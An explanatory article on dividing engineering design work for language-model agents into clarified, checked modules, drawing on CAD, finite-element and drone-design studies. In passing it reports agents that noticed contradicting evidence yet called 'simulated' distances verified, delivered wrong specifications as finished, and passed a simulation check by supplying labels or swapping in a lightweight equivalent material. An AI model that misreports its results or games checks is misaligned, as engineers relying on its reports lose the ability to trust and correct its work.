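Lei and colleagues then added a step in which an agent must agree on a specification with the engineer before any modelling starts. Given the same request, the agent asked seven questions, covering the size, material, load, supports, units, desired output and gravity. For some, it proposed an answer, such as a fully fixed base, that the engineer only had to confirm.

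The cube is a single example, but CADEngBench, Singh and Dubey's test of CAD code, shows how much a vague prompt can lower the pass rate. Only 1 of 60 designs passed all the checks at prompt level 1, compared with 20 of 60 at the more fully specified level 3. Some of that drop is unavoidable because no model can guess the hole spacing somebody has in mind, but a model can ask for it.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to let a model ask questions about a faulty brief in *Clarify Before You Draw*. They took complete descriptions of CAD parts and removed key dimensions or made them conflict. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, wrote the CAD code directly, 14.6% of its results weren't valid objects. When it could ask questions first, that fell to 4.8%, and the average distance between its shapes and the correct ones fell by 60%. For a pair of small models, one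 trained to ask questions and the other to write the code, only 0.9% of results were invalid.

In that test, another language model played the user. When people wrote the vague prompts and answered the questions for 100 parts, 12.2% of the trained pair's results were invalid. People's prompts and answers were probably harder to work with than the simulated ones.

Asking questions also takes up the engineer's time. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) had agents turn 50 written briefs into specifications for an optimiser that decides where a part needs material. With geometry tools, the main agent produced 44 correct specifications and refusals, up from 37, but it also delivered more wrong specifications as finished. These all passed the automatic rules, which check, for example, whether the supports hold the part still. Letting the agent ask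 questions, with a program supplying the right answers, corrected every remaining error. But the agent also asked about briefs that were already complete, and a busy engineer might start approving its suggestions without reading them.

### Which gaps are worth a question

A missing detail matters if supplying it would change the design. For example, two springs might share one unit of material, with each spring's stiffness equal to the cube of its share. The brief doesn't say how the load divides between them, so a model assumes a force of 0.25 on each and splits the material equally. Each spring then has a stiffness of 0.5³, or 0.125. The score to minimise is F × u, as it was for the bracket, which for a spring equals F²/k, where k is the stiffness. The total is 0.25²/0.125 + 0.25²/0.125 = 1, the lowest any split can give for these forces.

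If the real forces are 0.04 and 0.64, the same design scores 0.04²/0.125 + 0.64²/0.125 = 3.29. Giving the springs 0.2 and 0.8 of the material would have scored 1. The optimiser's result of 1 does not show that the assumption mattered, so the engineer has to test the finished design under the other possible loads.

*Consequence-guided clarification* (Yang and Wang, 2026) turns this example into a method. Someone lists the plausible readings of the brief, and a program computes a good design for each. The program accepts a design only if, under every reading still possible, its F × u is within 5% of the best value found for that reading. If no design qualifies, the program asks a question to rule out some readings, then checks again.

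The researchers tried this on 36 incompletely described problems from published papers. In 26 of them, the design for the most obvious reading failed under at least one other reading. The method required 105 questions, compared with 188 for asking about every open detail. The method always includes a question about the load's direction, because reversing a load turns tension into compression but leaves F × u unchanged. The researchers wrote the lists of readings themselves and simulated the answers. The method can't protect against a reading that nobody lists.

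The brief for the bracket might leave out how far from the bolts the pump's weight acts. Doubling that distance doubles the bending stress and makes a simple plate bend about eight times as far, so the model should ask for it, though it can leave questions about paint colour until later.

### What to ask for besides the answer

These results suggest asking a model for four things alongside its answer. The table shows what each might look like for the bracket.

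| What to ask for | Example |
|---|---|
| A status that can be "flawed", with the reason | Flawed: a plate of this size weighs 432 g, but the limit is 300 g |
| Any given value that the model changed or ignored | Ignored the measured deflection because it contradicts the load |
| The origin of every value: stated, calculated or assumed | Mass 10 kg, stated; force 98 N, calculated; alloy, assumed |
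| Questions whose answers would change the design | How far from the bolts does the pump's weight act? |

The second item would expose a repair like the one to the beam problem, and the third would expose the invented cube. If a program will use the answer, all four items belong in the structured part of the reply, not the prose. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes a system that works partly in this way. If an engineer mentions an "aerospace bracket" without naming a material, the system may assume the aluminium alloy 7075-T6. It writes that assumption into the specification, where a program checks that the values are physically possible. The check can't detect that the workshop stocks a different alloy, but an engineer reading the specification can correct the assumption in seconds.

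However, a model can only list the assumptions it recognises. Claude Sonnet 5 could have correctly labelled the beam's gauge reading as "stated" and still drawn the wrong conclusion from it. For a calculation that matters, it makes sense to have a model check the brief in a separate request before solving. Models found planted errors far more reliably when checking was the whole task, and a separate request doesn't change the format of the solving prompt. Yang and Wang didn't test this, but an engineer can try it by planting a contradiction in an old brief and seeing whether the model finds it.

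## Why does dividing a problem into checked modules help?

One wrong step can spoil a design, so a model that gets nearly every step right can still get most designs wrong. If each of n steps is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole design is right with probability pⁿ. When p is 95%, that is about 74% for six steps, 36% for 20 steps and under 1% for 100 steps.

Now suppose a check follows every step, and the model redoes any step that fails. Out of 1,000 attempts at a step, the model gets 950 right and 50 wrong. A check that catches 90% of errors rejects 45 of the wrong attempts and lets 5 through. It accepts 955 attempts, of which 950, or 99.5%, are right. In general, if the model gets a step right with probability p and the check catches a share d of the errors, an accepted step is right with probability p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − d)). The table shows the effect on a whole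 job when p is 95%.

| Share of errors the check catches | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 59% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Dividing the work without checking it doesn't help in this model. Whether the 20 steps go into one request or 20, the chance that all of them are right is still 36%.

A single check at the end also helps less than the same check at every step. Suppose the final check catches 90% of wrong designs and the model starts again after each rejection. For a 20-step job, 85% of the accepted designs are right, not much worse than the 90% with a check at every step, but each one takes about 47 steps of work on average instead of 21. For a 100-step job, nearly every attempt has an error, and only about 6% of the accepted designs are right.

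The formula holds only if the check never rejects correct work, a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, and errors are independent. Of the ways these conditions can fail, rejecting correct work does the least harm. If the check also rejects a tenth of the correct steps, the 20-step job still comes out right 89% of the time and takes about 23 attempts instead of 21.

Retries are a bigger problem because a model that has misread the brief may make the same error every time. If the check misses one error in ten at random, the faulty step has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts. Retries therefore need a limit, after which a person looks at the step, and each retry should give the model new information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that models correcting their own reasoning without outside evidence don't reliably improve it and sometimes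 make it worse. In one comparison it describes, a model that was right 94% of the time corrected only 16.7% of its own errors.

Errors aren't independent either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors after their own earlier errors. It also reports a similar pattern in 20% to 48% of failed agent runs read by hand, depending on the benchmark, though deciding whether a step was correct often took judgement. A long unchecked run therefore has a lower chance of success than pⁿ. Checks have a second benefit, because a step that fails its check can be kept out of what the model reads next.

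### A million steps in a row

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. The leading models of 2025 could usually manage five or six disks but failed with more.

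The researchers gave each move to a separate model call, which received only the information needed for that move. The system checked each move by vote, sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). When p is 99% and k is 4, a wrong move wins about once in 96 million votes, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is about 99%. Without voting, a model with a 1% error rate would be expected to fail after about 100 moves. The system finished the puzzle with no errors, using relatively small models.

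The researchers acknowledge that a short program can also solve this puzzle. They also supplied the steps, which an engineer has to work out first. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If most calls enter the pump's weight as 10 newtons instead of 98, voting selects the wrong number. For engineering work, a hand calculation or a solver is a better check than more votes from the same model.

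### Most errors enter early

The earlier an error enters a job, the more work is wasted if nobody checks until the end. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly answering questions that required web searches or code. The error that led to failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it showed was another 67% of the run. In a 20-step job, that means an error at about step 4 that nobody sees until about step 17.

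In 72% of the failed runs, the agents received information that contradicted the error before the run ended. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Some agents noticed the contradiction but carried on. One remarked that its distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was looking for as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

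Restoring a saved copy would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it. Restoring yesterday's file for the bracket doesn't help if the plan has the wrong load.

These figures come from an AI annotator, Anthropic's Claude, and no person has checked a sample of its labels. On the 88 runs that people had labelled earlier, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of where they did 59% of the time. The dataset also contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch an error and recover.

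### Smaller steps are also easier

The formula treats p as fixed, but a smaller task can raise it. Researchers can test this with an ablation, removing one part of a system and measuring how much worse it performs. Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*. Their system turns a written description of a building frame into a script for SAP2000, a commercial structural analysis program.

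The description gives a grid and the number of storeys in each cell. One agent turns it into a plan of every floor. Separate agents then place each floor's nodes (the points where members meet), girders and slabs, and another joins the floors with columns. A program checks that no node appears twice, that every girder ends at an existing node and that every node connects to something. If a floor fails, the agents generate it again. Other agents add the supports and loads and write the script. A run counted as correct only if the calculated responses were within 1% of those from a model the researchers had built by hand.

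The full system was right in 90% of its runs across ten frames. The researchers then merged some of the steps and ran each version ten times on three of the frames.

| Version | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| No division into floors | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| One agent for nodes, girders and slabs | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| One agent for the whole script | 0% | 0% | 0% |

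The version without floors still had geometry checks, and its errors often showed up there. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from the harder task rather than from missing checks. In the full system, the remaining errors were mostly wrong section properties and missing or extra loads, which entered after the geometry had passed its checks.

The agents ran on two fairly small open-weight models, and a stronger model might need less division. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never produced a correct script when asked to write a whole one at once, but this is weak evidence for division. SAP2000 needs exact table names and could load only 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts, while the divided system had a template of the commands in its prompt.

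*A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) describes a similar ablation on flat frames. An agent that had to both work out the geometry and write the code struggled, even with the same instructions as the separate agents for each task.

A small step may be easier partly because it needs a shorter context, the text a model is given to work from. Models become less reliable as the context grows, and the agent placing girders on the second floor doesn't need the wind loads. Dividing the problem also forces people to specify the work more clearly, because one module can use another's output only if both follow the same format. For the bracket, the strength module might have to pass on "thickness, mm" and "mass, g" rather than a paragraph about the plate.

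Faults are also easier to locate. If a column fails its check, the cause is probably in one of the two floors it joins. *EngiAgent* (2026) presents a system that can send an error back to whichever agent should fix it. When the agents had to work in a fixed order instead, the system produced fewer numerical solutions and fewer feasible ones.

Finally, some modules don't need a language model. In the building system, a short program converts coordinates into node numbers. *RocketAgent* (2026) mentions a system by Chen and Bao that designs reinforced-concrete beams to a building code, partly with conventional software. For the bracket, a CAD program can calculate the mass and a finite element program can calculate the stress.

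Divided systems usually make more model calls, but extra attempts didn't account for the whole advantage of one such system in a small test on seven digital circuits. *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes the system, which writes a description of what a circuit should do and a sketch of its structure before any code. It completed all seven circuits. With a more generous budget of attempts, a model that wrote the code directly completed one, and a model that wrote it directly and then repaired it completed two.

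A bad plan can cancel these gains. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models built catapults, vehicles and other machines in a physics game. One agent split the machine into functional parts and others built them. Dividing the work this way raised the average score when a strong model wrote the plan. With weaker models it could do harm, because the other agents kept refining a mechanism that should have been replaced.

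### Define the design before searching for the best one

*How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design And Manufacturing?* (Makatura, Foshey and colleagues, 2023), the first broad study of language models in those fields, tested GPT-4 on designs ranging from furniture to a quadcopter and recommended an order for the work. GPT-4 is now several generations old and its particular failures are out of date, but the recommended order is still useful.

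It applies to inverse design, which starts from the performance someone wants and searches for a design that provides it. The researchers suggested three requests:

1. Define the design space, meaning the dimensions that may change and their limits, and write the code for it.
2. Define the performance measures and constraints, with code that calls the first piece by name.
3. Write the search, with code that calls the second piece.

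Dividing a problem into modules keeps each request short, because the request needs to include only the name of the earlier code and what it returns. This may help with what researchers called GPT-4's "short memory". While optimising a chair, GPT-4 proposed sensible limits for the dimensions but left them out of the code. When the user asked for them, it supplied different limits.

The researchers worked on the study's cabinet in much the same order. They gave GPT-4 a design with adjustable dimensions and asked for functions to calculate the cabinet's storage volume and material cost. A person checked the functions. GPT-4 then wrote a script that passed them to a standard optimiser, which found a low-cost cabinet with the required 5,000 cubic inches (82 litres) of storage.

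Leaving the search to an optimiser changed the result in another test, where the user asked for the most stable small table without asking for a calculation. GPT-4 answered in words that the legs should be as long as the limits allowed, because this would lower the centre of mass. When GPT-4 wrote code for an optimiser instead, both the legs and the top came out as small as possible.

The quadcopter took off, hovered and landed, though people had to correct the rotation of some screw holes and reshape the ends of the frame by hand. The researchers also had difficulty getting GPT-4 to revise parts it had finished. They concluded that each part should ideally be final before the next one starts, which is possible only if the parts are loosely coupled. The study is a collection of examples, and it didn't compare finishing one part at a time with making a single large request.

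For the bracket, the design space might be a plate thickness between 4 and 10 mm and a few other dimensions. The performance functions would return mass, stress and natural frequency. Before any search, the engineer can halve the thickness from 8 to 4 mm and check that the stress rises fourfold and the frequency falls from 120 to about 42 hertz. This takes a minute and would expose a wrong formula, but not a load of 10 newtons instead of 98, because the stress would still rise fourfold, from 0.5 to 2 MPa. Calculating one stress by hand and comparing it with the function's result would expose the wrong load.

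### A simulation built in verified steps

MarkovSim, a system that Lei and colleagues published in October 2026, divides and checks the work of a whole finite element analysis. Once the engineer has confirmed the specification, a planning agent divides the work into stages and steps, such as creating the part or applying the loads. The agent asks about anything the specification leaves open, and the engineer approves the plan before any modelling starts.

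Every step has a contract with an objective, an approach and a verification. For the bracket, one step's objective might be to apply the pump's weight. The approach would be to put a downward force of 98 newtons on the mounting holes, and the verification would be to read the total force back from the model and check its direction in a picture. This would catch a script that applied 10 newtons instead of 98, but not the same mistake in the plan.

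A second agent carries out the plan one step at a time. It writes a script for Abaqus, a commercial finite element program, and runs it on a temporary copy of the model. Each step must pass two checks: Abaqus must report no errors, and the result must match the physics in the contract. For the second check, the agent reads back values such as the type and number of elements, and renders images to check shapes, positions and directions. If the step passes both checks, the system commits it by updating the main model. Otherwise the agent writes down a diagnosis and tries again. After a set number of failures, it asks the engineer.

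The system also clears the agent's context whenever the agent starts to write, check or repair a step. The agent then starts with the current step's contract and a list of what the model contains, and can look up older records in files. Each fresh start took about 11,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the context never passed 55,000 tokens, even in a run of 1,144 calls to the language model.

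Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems three times each, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problems included a plate with a hot spot, a vibrating beam and an L-shaped bracket that buckles sideways. In 16 of the 18 runs, the answer was within 10% of the published value.

The agent made 134 repairs, and 117 of them stayed within the step where the fault arose. Eight faults got past their own step's checks and into the main model:

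- Two were in the plan, which had left out a detail that a later step needed.
- Four were scripts that departed from the plan without the check noticing.
- Two were conflicts between steps that were each correct alone.

The agent used the other 17 repairs to correct seven of the eight. It had to undo the faulty work, redo it and rebuild whatever depended on it.

Both failed runs involved a fault that had passed its own step's checks. In one, two steps used different units. The mismatch appeared only when the agent extracted the result, after almost the whole model had been built on it, and the attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without an answer. In the other, the stress had the right size but the wrong sign, which turns tension into compression. Both layers of checking and the reviewer missed this. Lei and colleagues recommend stronger checks by ordinary programs,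 especially across steps. A program that required every module to state its units would be an easy first step.

The runs also stopped at 134 review checkpoints, which is the same as the number of repairs only by coincidence. The reviewer approved the work at 107 checkpoints and made corrections at 27. All 27 corrections were about engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape implied by a drawing, not the software. The bracket problem needed three or four corrections in every run, while a tapered beam needed none.

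However, the reviewer was an AI agent standing in for an engineer. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the one doing the work, so some of the success may be due to the reviewer. The study also had no undivided version for comparison. It shows where faults were stopped and where they got through, but not how much dividing the problem improved the results.

### What a check should report back

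The easiest automatic check is the solver's error message. Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) tested its value in *CAX-Agent* on 50 simple simulations of beams, plates and similar parts in the program MAPDL. With no repair, 69% of runs finished. Fixed repair rules, such as doubling the element size when the mesh failed, raised this to 77%. When a model read the error log and rewrote the script, 93% finished.

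A run counted as finished if it produced a picture of the results, so these percentages don't measure correctness. Two people also scored the pictures from 0 to 4 without knowing which method had produced them. The main rater's average score rose from 2.74 with no repair to 3.59 with repair by the model. The model had up to three retries and the fixed rules had one, so the extra attempts may explain part of the model's lead over the rules.

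Nearly all of the best model's failures in MecEng's rigid-body tests were silent errors, which produce no error message. A check can find them only by comparing the result with the brief.

*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated check for engineering designs. Its benchmark, Hephaestus-CCX, has 50 engineering briefs with numerical limits. One is for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle, with requirements including main tubes that measure 25.4 mm across, stress below 246.7 MPa, and no more than 25 mm of movement at the driver's helmet. An agent writes CAD code and submits the assembled design. A separate program then meshes the design, runs a finite element analysis and reports which requirements failed.

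Four models, each run at two reasoning settings, made 400 first attempts in total, and none of these met every requirement of its brief. After one round of feedback, one of the 400 revised designs met them all. The average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points, but the gain varied widely. GPT-5.5 at its second-highest reasoning setting went from about 16% to 39%, while Claude Opus 4.7 got slightly worse on single parts in one setting. More reasoning within a single attempt didn't consistently help.

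The researchers also tested two tools without the simulation feedback. One was a written blueprint that divides each part into simple construction units and fixes details such as mating faces and hole patterns before the agent writes any CAD code. On average, it raised the share of requirements met by only 0.3 points for the GPT models and 3.9 for the Claude models. The other tool rendered the design in 21 views, including close-ups and x-ray views, and raised the GPT models' share by 6.3 points. This fits the arithmetic, in which dividing a problem helps little until something checks the pieces. On two other tests, which only compared shapes with a reference, the blueprint helped the GPT models more.

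In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts with all of these tools. It met 60.5% of the requirements, up from 38.8% in the earlier two-attempt test, and nine of the 50 designs met every requirement. Each brief took an average of 68 minutes of model time instead of about 10.

The feedback also became more detailed, so repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement. Results jumped when the agent first received the 21 views, and again after the sixth attempt, when the reports began to include the size of each shortfall and the load case that caused it, instead of mostly just pass or fail. Similarly, in the machine-building game, the models could use a bare score to see which design was better, but a report of what had moved, tipped over or broken was more useful for fixing a design. For the bracket, "natural frequency 42 Hz, too close to the pump's 50 Hz" is better feedback than "vibration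 check failed".

When an agent worked repeatedly against one check, some of the nine successful designs became better structures. A steel column that was too slender became a braced box of four members, and a launcher lost fragile details and gained a simpler, stiffer body. But in three cases the physics was already mostly right, and the agent only supplied names, mass values or labels that the checking program needed. A spacecraft panel passed after the agent replaced its solid material with a material equivalent to a lightweight sandwich panel, which cut its mass per square metre from about 70 kg to 4.2 kg. The outline hardly changed, so an engineer would have to read the material data to find the difference.

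## When does division into modules fail, and who should do it?

A module can pass its own check while the whole design fails. The thinner bracket, for example, passed its stress check but would have vibrated badly. Division works well if changing one module rarely changes the right answer in another.

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, described in 1962 the kind of system that divides well into modules. In his example, good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms of a building, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the differences even out within each room in a few hours and across the building in days. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable, because the links within each part are strong and those between parts are weak but not zero. Each room behaves almost independently for the first few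 hours, and after that it depends only on the average temperatures of the other rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building.

Designers rely on the same property when they divide a product. The cells, wiring and cooling inside a drone's battery depend closely on one another, but the frame's designer needs only a few totals, such as the battery's mass and size. Designers still have to keep those totals up to date, and some of them strongly affect the design.

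### A drone that keeps getting heavier

Suppose a drone carries a 1 kg payload. The battery makes up 40% of the total mass, and the structure, including the motors and electronics, makes up 25%. The total mass M is then 1 + 0.65M, so M = 1/(1 − 0.65) = 2.86 kg. Published design methods make similar assumptions. For example, *Design Automation and Optimization Methodology for Electric Multicopter UAVs* (2019) treats the airframe as a fixed share of the total mass.

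To make the drone fly longer, the engineer raises the battery's share to 45%. The total mass rises by 17%, to 1/(1 − 0.70) = 3.33 kg. The larger battery needs a stronger frame and motors, and lifting those takes an even larger battery.

| | Battery at 40% | Battery at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 1,000 g | 1,000 g |
| Battery | 1,143 g | 1,500 g |
| Structure | 714 g | 833 g |
| Total | 2,857 g | 3,333 g |

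Suppose the first version hovers for 20 minutes and the brief requires 22. A battery module that treats the total mass as fixed sets the battery at 45% of 2,857 g, or 1,286 g. This battery stores 12.5% more energy than the first, so the module predicts 22.5 minutes and passes its own check. But the heavier battery raises the drone's total mass, and with the same propellers, the power needed to hover rises with total mass to the power of 1.5. At a total mass of 3,333 g, the battery holds 31% more energy than in the first version, but hovering takes 26% more power, so the drone stays up for only 20.8 minutes.

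No battery of this type can meet the brief. Hover time is energy divided by power. If the battery makes up a share b of the total mass M, its energy is proportional to bM and the power needed to M¹·⁵, so hover time is proportional to b/√M. Since M = 1/(0.75 − b), hover time peaks when the battery is 50% of the total mass, where the drone weighs 4 kg and hovers for 21.1 minutes. *Flying batteries* (2019) finds a similar peak, at two thirds of the total mass, for a drone whose other parts don't grow with the battery. If a module holds the total mass fixed, there is no such peak, and a bigger battery always appears better.

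### Writing down what depends on what

A design structure matrix (DSM) shows such loops before anyone starts work. It lists the parts down the side and across the top of a table and marks which part needs information from which. *Reading a DSM*, an online guide, warns that engineers use two opposite layouts. In the layout below, each row shows what information a part needs from the others.

| Needs information from: | Payload mount | Radio | Battery | Motors and propellers | Frame | Control tuning |
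|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload mount | – | | | | | |
| Radio | | – | | | | |
| Battery | | X | – | X | | |
| Motors and propellers | X | | X | – | X | |
| Frame | X | | X | X | – | |
| Control tuning | X | | X | X | X | – |

The battery row has two marks because the radio and the motors draw power. The frame row has a mark under "Battery" because a heavier battery needs a heavier mount. *A Sequential Framework for Urban Drone Delivery* (2026) recalculates the mount's mass whenever the battery's mass changes.

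*Tools For Innovation*, an MIT lecture by Roemer and Eppinger (2002), gives a simple method for ordering the work. Parts with empty rows go first because they need nothing from the others, parts with empty columns go last, and whatever remains is coupled. The payload mount and the radio can therefore go first, in parallel, and the control tuning goes last. The battery, motors and frame form a loop, so no order lets each one start with finished inputs.

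Somebody has to break the loop with assumptions. *Tearing a DSM* explains how to choose them by finding marks whose removal would leave an order with no loops, then assuming a value for each. For the drone, removing the two marks above the diagonal would be enough. The team assumes how much power the motors draw and how much the frame weighs, designs all three parts, then compares the results with the assumptions and repeats.

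Leaving a cell empty also assumes that one part doesn't affect another. The drone's matrix has 12 marks and 18 empty cells. A wrong mark wastes some effort, but if a cell is wrongly left empty, nobody checks that dependency.

### Dividing by decisions instead of steps

A matrix shows which dependencies a division would cut, but someone still has to choose where to cut. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program. The program reads lines of text, makes every version of each line that can be produced by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints them all in alphabetical order.

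The first division followed the flowchart, with modules to read, shift, sort and print. In the second, each module hid one decision from the others, such as how the program stores the lines. Both divisions work and could even produce the same running program, but a new storage format requires edits to every module in the first and to only one in the second. Parnas concluded that it is almost always wrong to start from a flowchart. He recommended listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of them.

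His evidence was worked examples, not measurements. He thought the second division was easier to understand, but called that judgment subjective. He also warned that a program divided this way could run more slowly unless programmers implemented it carefully.

The drone's type of battery cell is likely to change, perhaps because a supplier stops making it. The battery module should therefore hide the cells and expose only its mass, size, energy and maximum power to the other modules. Engineers can then replace the cells without affecting anything else, as long as those values stay the same. But physical parts can hide less than software can. A program can hide a storage format completely, but the drone's frame has to carry the battery's mass whatever cells are inside.

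Many systems built on language models still divide the work by steps. *LLM-Driven Framework for Industrial Design Automation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four modules: specification, quantification, surrogate and prototype. Steps are easy to check because each one ends with a result, and they may be enough for a single analysis. By Parnas's reasoning, though, a change to the brief, such as a new payload, could mean reworking every step.

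### Keeping coupled modules consistent

Most real designs keep some coupling between modules, however well engineers divide them. One remedy is an interface contract that lists the assumptions behind a module as well as what it supplies. The battery's contract would give its mass, 1,286 g, and the total mass it was designed for, 2,857 g. A short program that added up the parts would get 3,000 g instead and reject the result. Contracts should also state units, to prevent mismatches like MarkovSim's.

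A budget with a margin gives each module a limit and keeps something in reserve. *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering* describes the same spiral in spacecraft, where one subsystem gets heavier because another did. A margin can stop the spiral by absorbing the growth. For early studies, one method in the European Space Agency's *Margin philosophy for science assessment studies* (2012) adds 20% to a spacecraft's dry mass before calculating the propellant.

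For the drone, a 20% margin means designing the frame and motors for 3,429 g instead of 2,857 g. They then weigh 857 g, which is 143 g more than the first version needed, and leave up to 1,571 g for the battery. The battery can therefore grow to 1,500 g without a redesign of the frame. The margin doesn't improve the hover time, because the motors still have to lift the extra mass.

The modules can also exchange updated values until they agree. With the battery at 45%, the drone's total mass goes from 2,857 g to 3,000, 3,100 and 3,170 g, and comes within 10 g of the right answer after 11 passes. *Multi-Domain Physics-Based MDO of Multirotor UAVs* (2026) states that this works only if each extra kilogram of total mass requires less than a kilogram of extra parts. Here it requires 0.70 kg. If it required a full kilogram, the mass would grow without limit.

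The solver in that paper typically takes 25 to 50 passes and finishes in under 50 milliseconds. A conventional program should run a loop like this one, because a chain of language model agents would be slower and could make a new error on every pass. When one pass takes a day, as it could with the fuller stent simulation, the team has time for only a few and needs good starting assumptions. Roemer and Eppinger distinguish planned iterations like these from unplanned ones, in which a team fixes its own mistakes.

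Contracts, budgets and iteration deal only with dependencies that somebody has recognised. A test of the whole system can reveal the others. NASA's *Rules for the Design, Development, and Operation of Flight Systems* include end-to-end checks of phasing and polarity, and an earlier edition also lists "Test As You Fly". Polarity errors can arise between modules. For example, a tilt sensor and a flight controller can each pass their own tests, but if someone mounts the sensor backwards, the controller will push a tilting drone further over. For the mass loop, the equivalent test is to attach the payload and time the hover.

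### How well do models divide a problem?

Massoudi and Fuge (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Conceptual Systems Engineering and Design*, had language models divide a solar-powered water filter into parts and write a small simulation for each. They tested two systems, one with nine roles, including a supervisor, a coder and a ranker, and one with two agents, one to propose designs and one to criticise them. The researchers fixed these roles, but the models chose the parts of the filter. They did 60 runs with two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek R1, both now well out of date.

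The system with the best score didn't divide the problem. With DeepSeek at its least random setting, the two-agent system put the entire filter into a single part, and all of its scripts ran. The nine-role system with the same model averaged five to six parts, and at most 35% of its scripts ran. The test checked only whether each script started and showed its help text, so it couldn't reveal wrong physics.

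Massoudi and Fuge therefore read the best designs themselves. The best from the nine-role system had eight parts, each with a substantial script, while the best from the two-agent system had four parts with a few lines of code each. But the eight-part design contained errors that would spread to other parts. Its solar model left out the panel's area. Its pump model used water's specific gravity (about 1) in place of its density (about 1,000 kg per cubic metre). If the pump's calculated power is a thousand times too low, even a correct formula for the solar panel will give a panel that is far too small.

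In both systems, the links between parts were poorly specified. The eight-part design also did not cover microbe removal, which the brief required. A requirement that belongs to no module can be missed even when every module passes its own check. Comparing the list of requirements with the list of modules would reveal the gap.

Two other studies tested a narrower skill, rearranging a matrix that already contains the right marks. Jiang, Xie and Luo (2025), in *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization of Design Structure Matrix*, asked models to order parts or activities so that as few marks as possible fell above the diagonal. A program counted those marks, and the model received earlier attempts with their scores before it tried again.

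One matrix covered 12 activities in the design of an uncrewed combat aircraft. In a single try, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left an average of 6.6 marks above the diagonal when it was given the names of the activities, and 11.9 when it was given only codes. After 20 tries, the figures were 6.0 with names and 6.4 with codes. The names probably help because design work has a familiar order, with requirements before prototypes. A specialised algorithm that tried 10,000 orders matched the model on three matrices and did better on the fourth.

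Names had a different effect when the task was to group parts into modules. Jiang and Luo (2026), in *Design Structure Matrix Modularization with Large Language Models*, used a score in which lower is better. Each mark inside a module adds the number of parts in that module to the score, and each mark between modules adds the number of parts in the whole matrix. They also weight each mark by the strength of the dependency. The drone has 12 marks and six parts, so it scores 12 × 6 = 72 undivided. Grouping the battery, motors and frame puts five marks inside a three-part module and leaves seven outside, which lowers the score to 5 × 3 + 7 × 6 = 57.

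The drone's lowest possible score, 53, requires putting the payload mount in the same module as the control tuning. The two share one mark, but one is hardware and the other is software, so few engineers would group them. A model given the names might also reject this grouping and get a worse score as a result.

Jiang and Luo propose much the same explanation for their results. They tested three models on five matrices and compared the scores with the best score from 10,000 runs of a conventional search. The table shows how far the models' average scores were above the search's best score on the two largest matrices, first with names and then without.

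| Model | Heat exchanger, 17 parts | Helicopter, 19 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6%, then 1.2% | 3.6%, then 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.1%, then 12.5% | 1.5%, then 8.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 8.6%, then 18.7% | 12.6%, then 2.6% |

Domain knowledge consistently did harm on complex matrices only for Claude, although the paper's summary calls the harm consistent without naming a model. Names helped GPT-5.2 on both matrices and Qwen on one. The score measures only the pattern of marks, so a worse score doesn't necessarily mean the modules would be worse for an engineering team.

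### A wing designed by a team of agents

In *Engineering.ai*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested a division of work that people had chosen. They set up agents for aerodynamics, noise, structure and optimisation, with a "Chief Engineer" agent to plan and coordinate the work. All ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was to design a small aluminium drone wing that would be light, quiet and efficient. The whole process took two to three hours.

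The paper reports a success rate of 100% across 432 structural simulations, meaning that every mesh and solver run worked. This rate doesn't measure whether the wing was a good design. The final design has a predicted stress of 224 MPa, compared with 274 MPa for the best simulated one. But the prediction comes from a statistical model with an uncertainty of 51 MPa, about as large as the predicted improvement.

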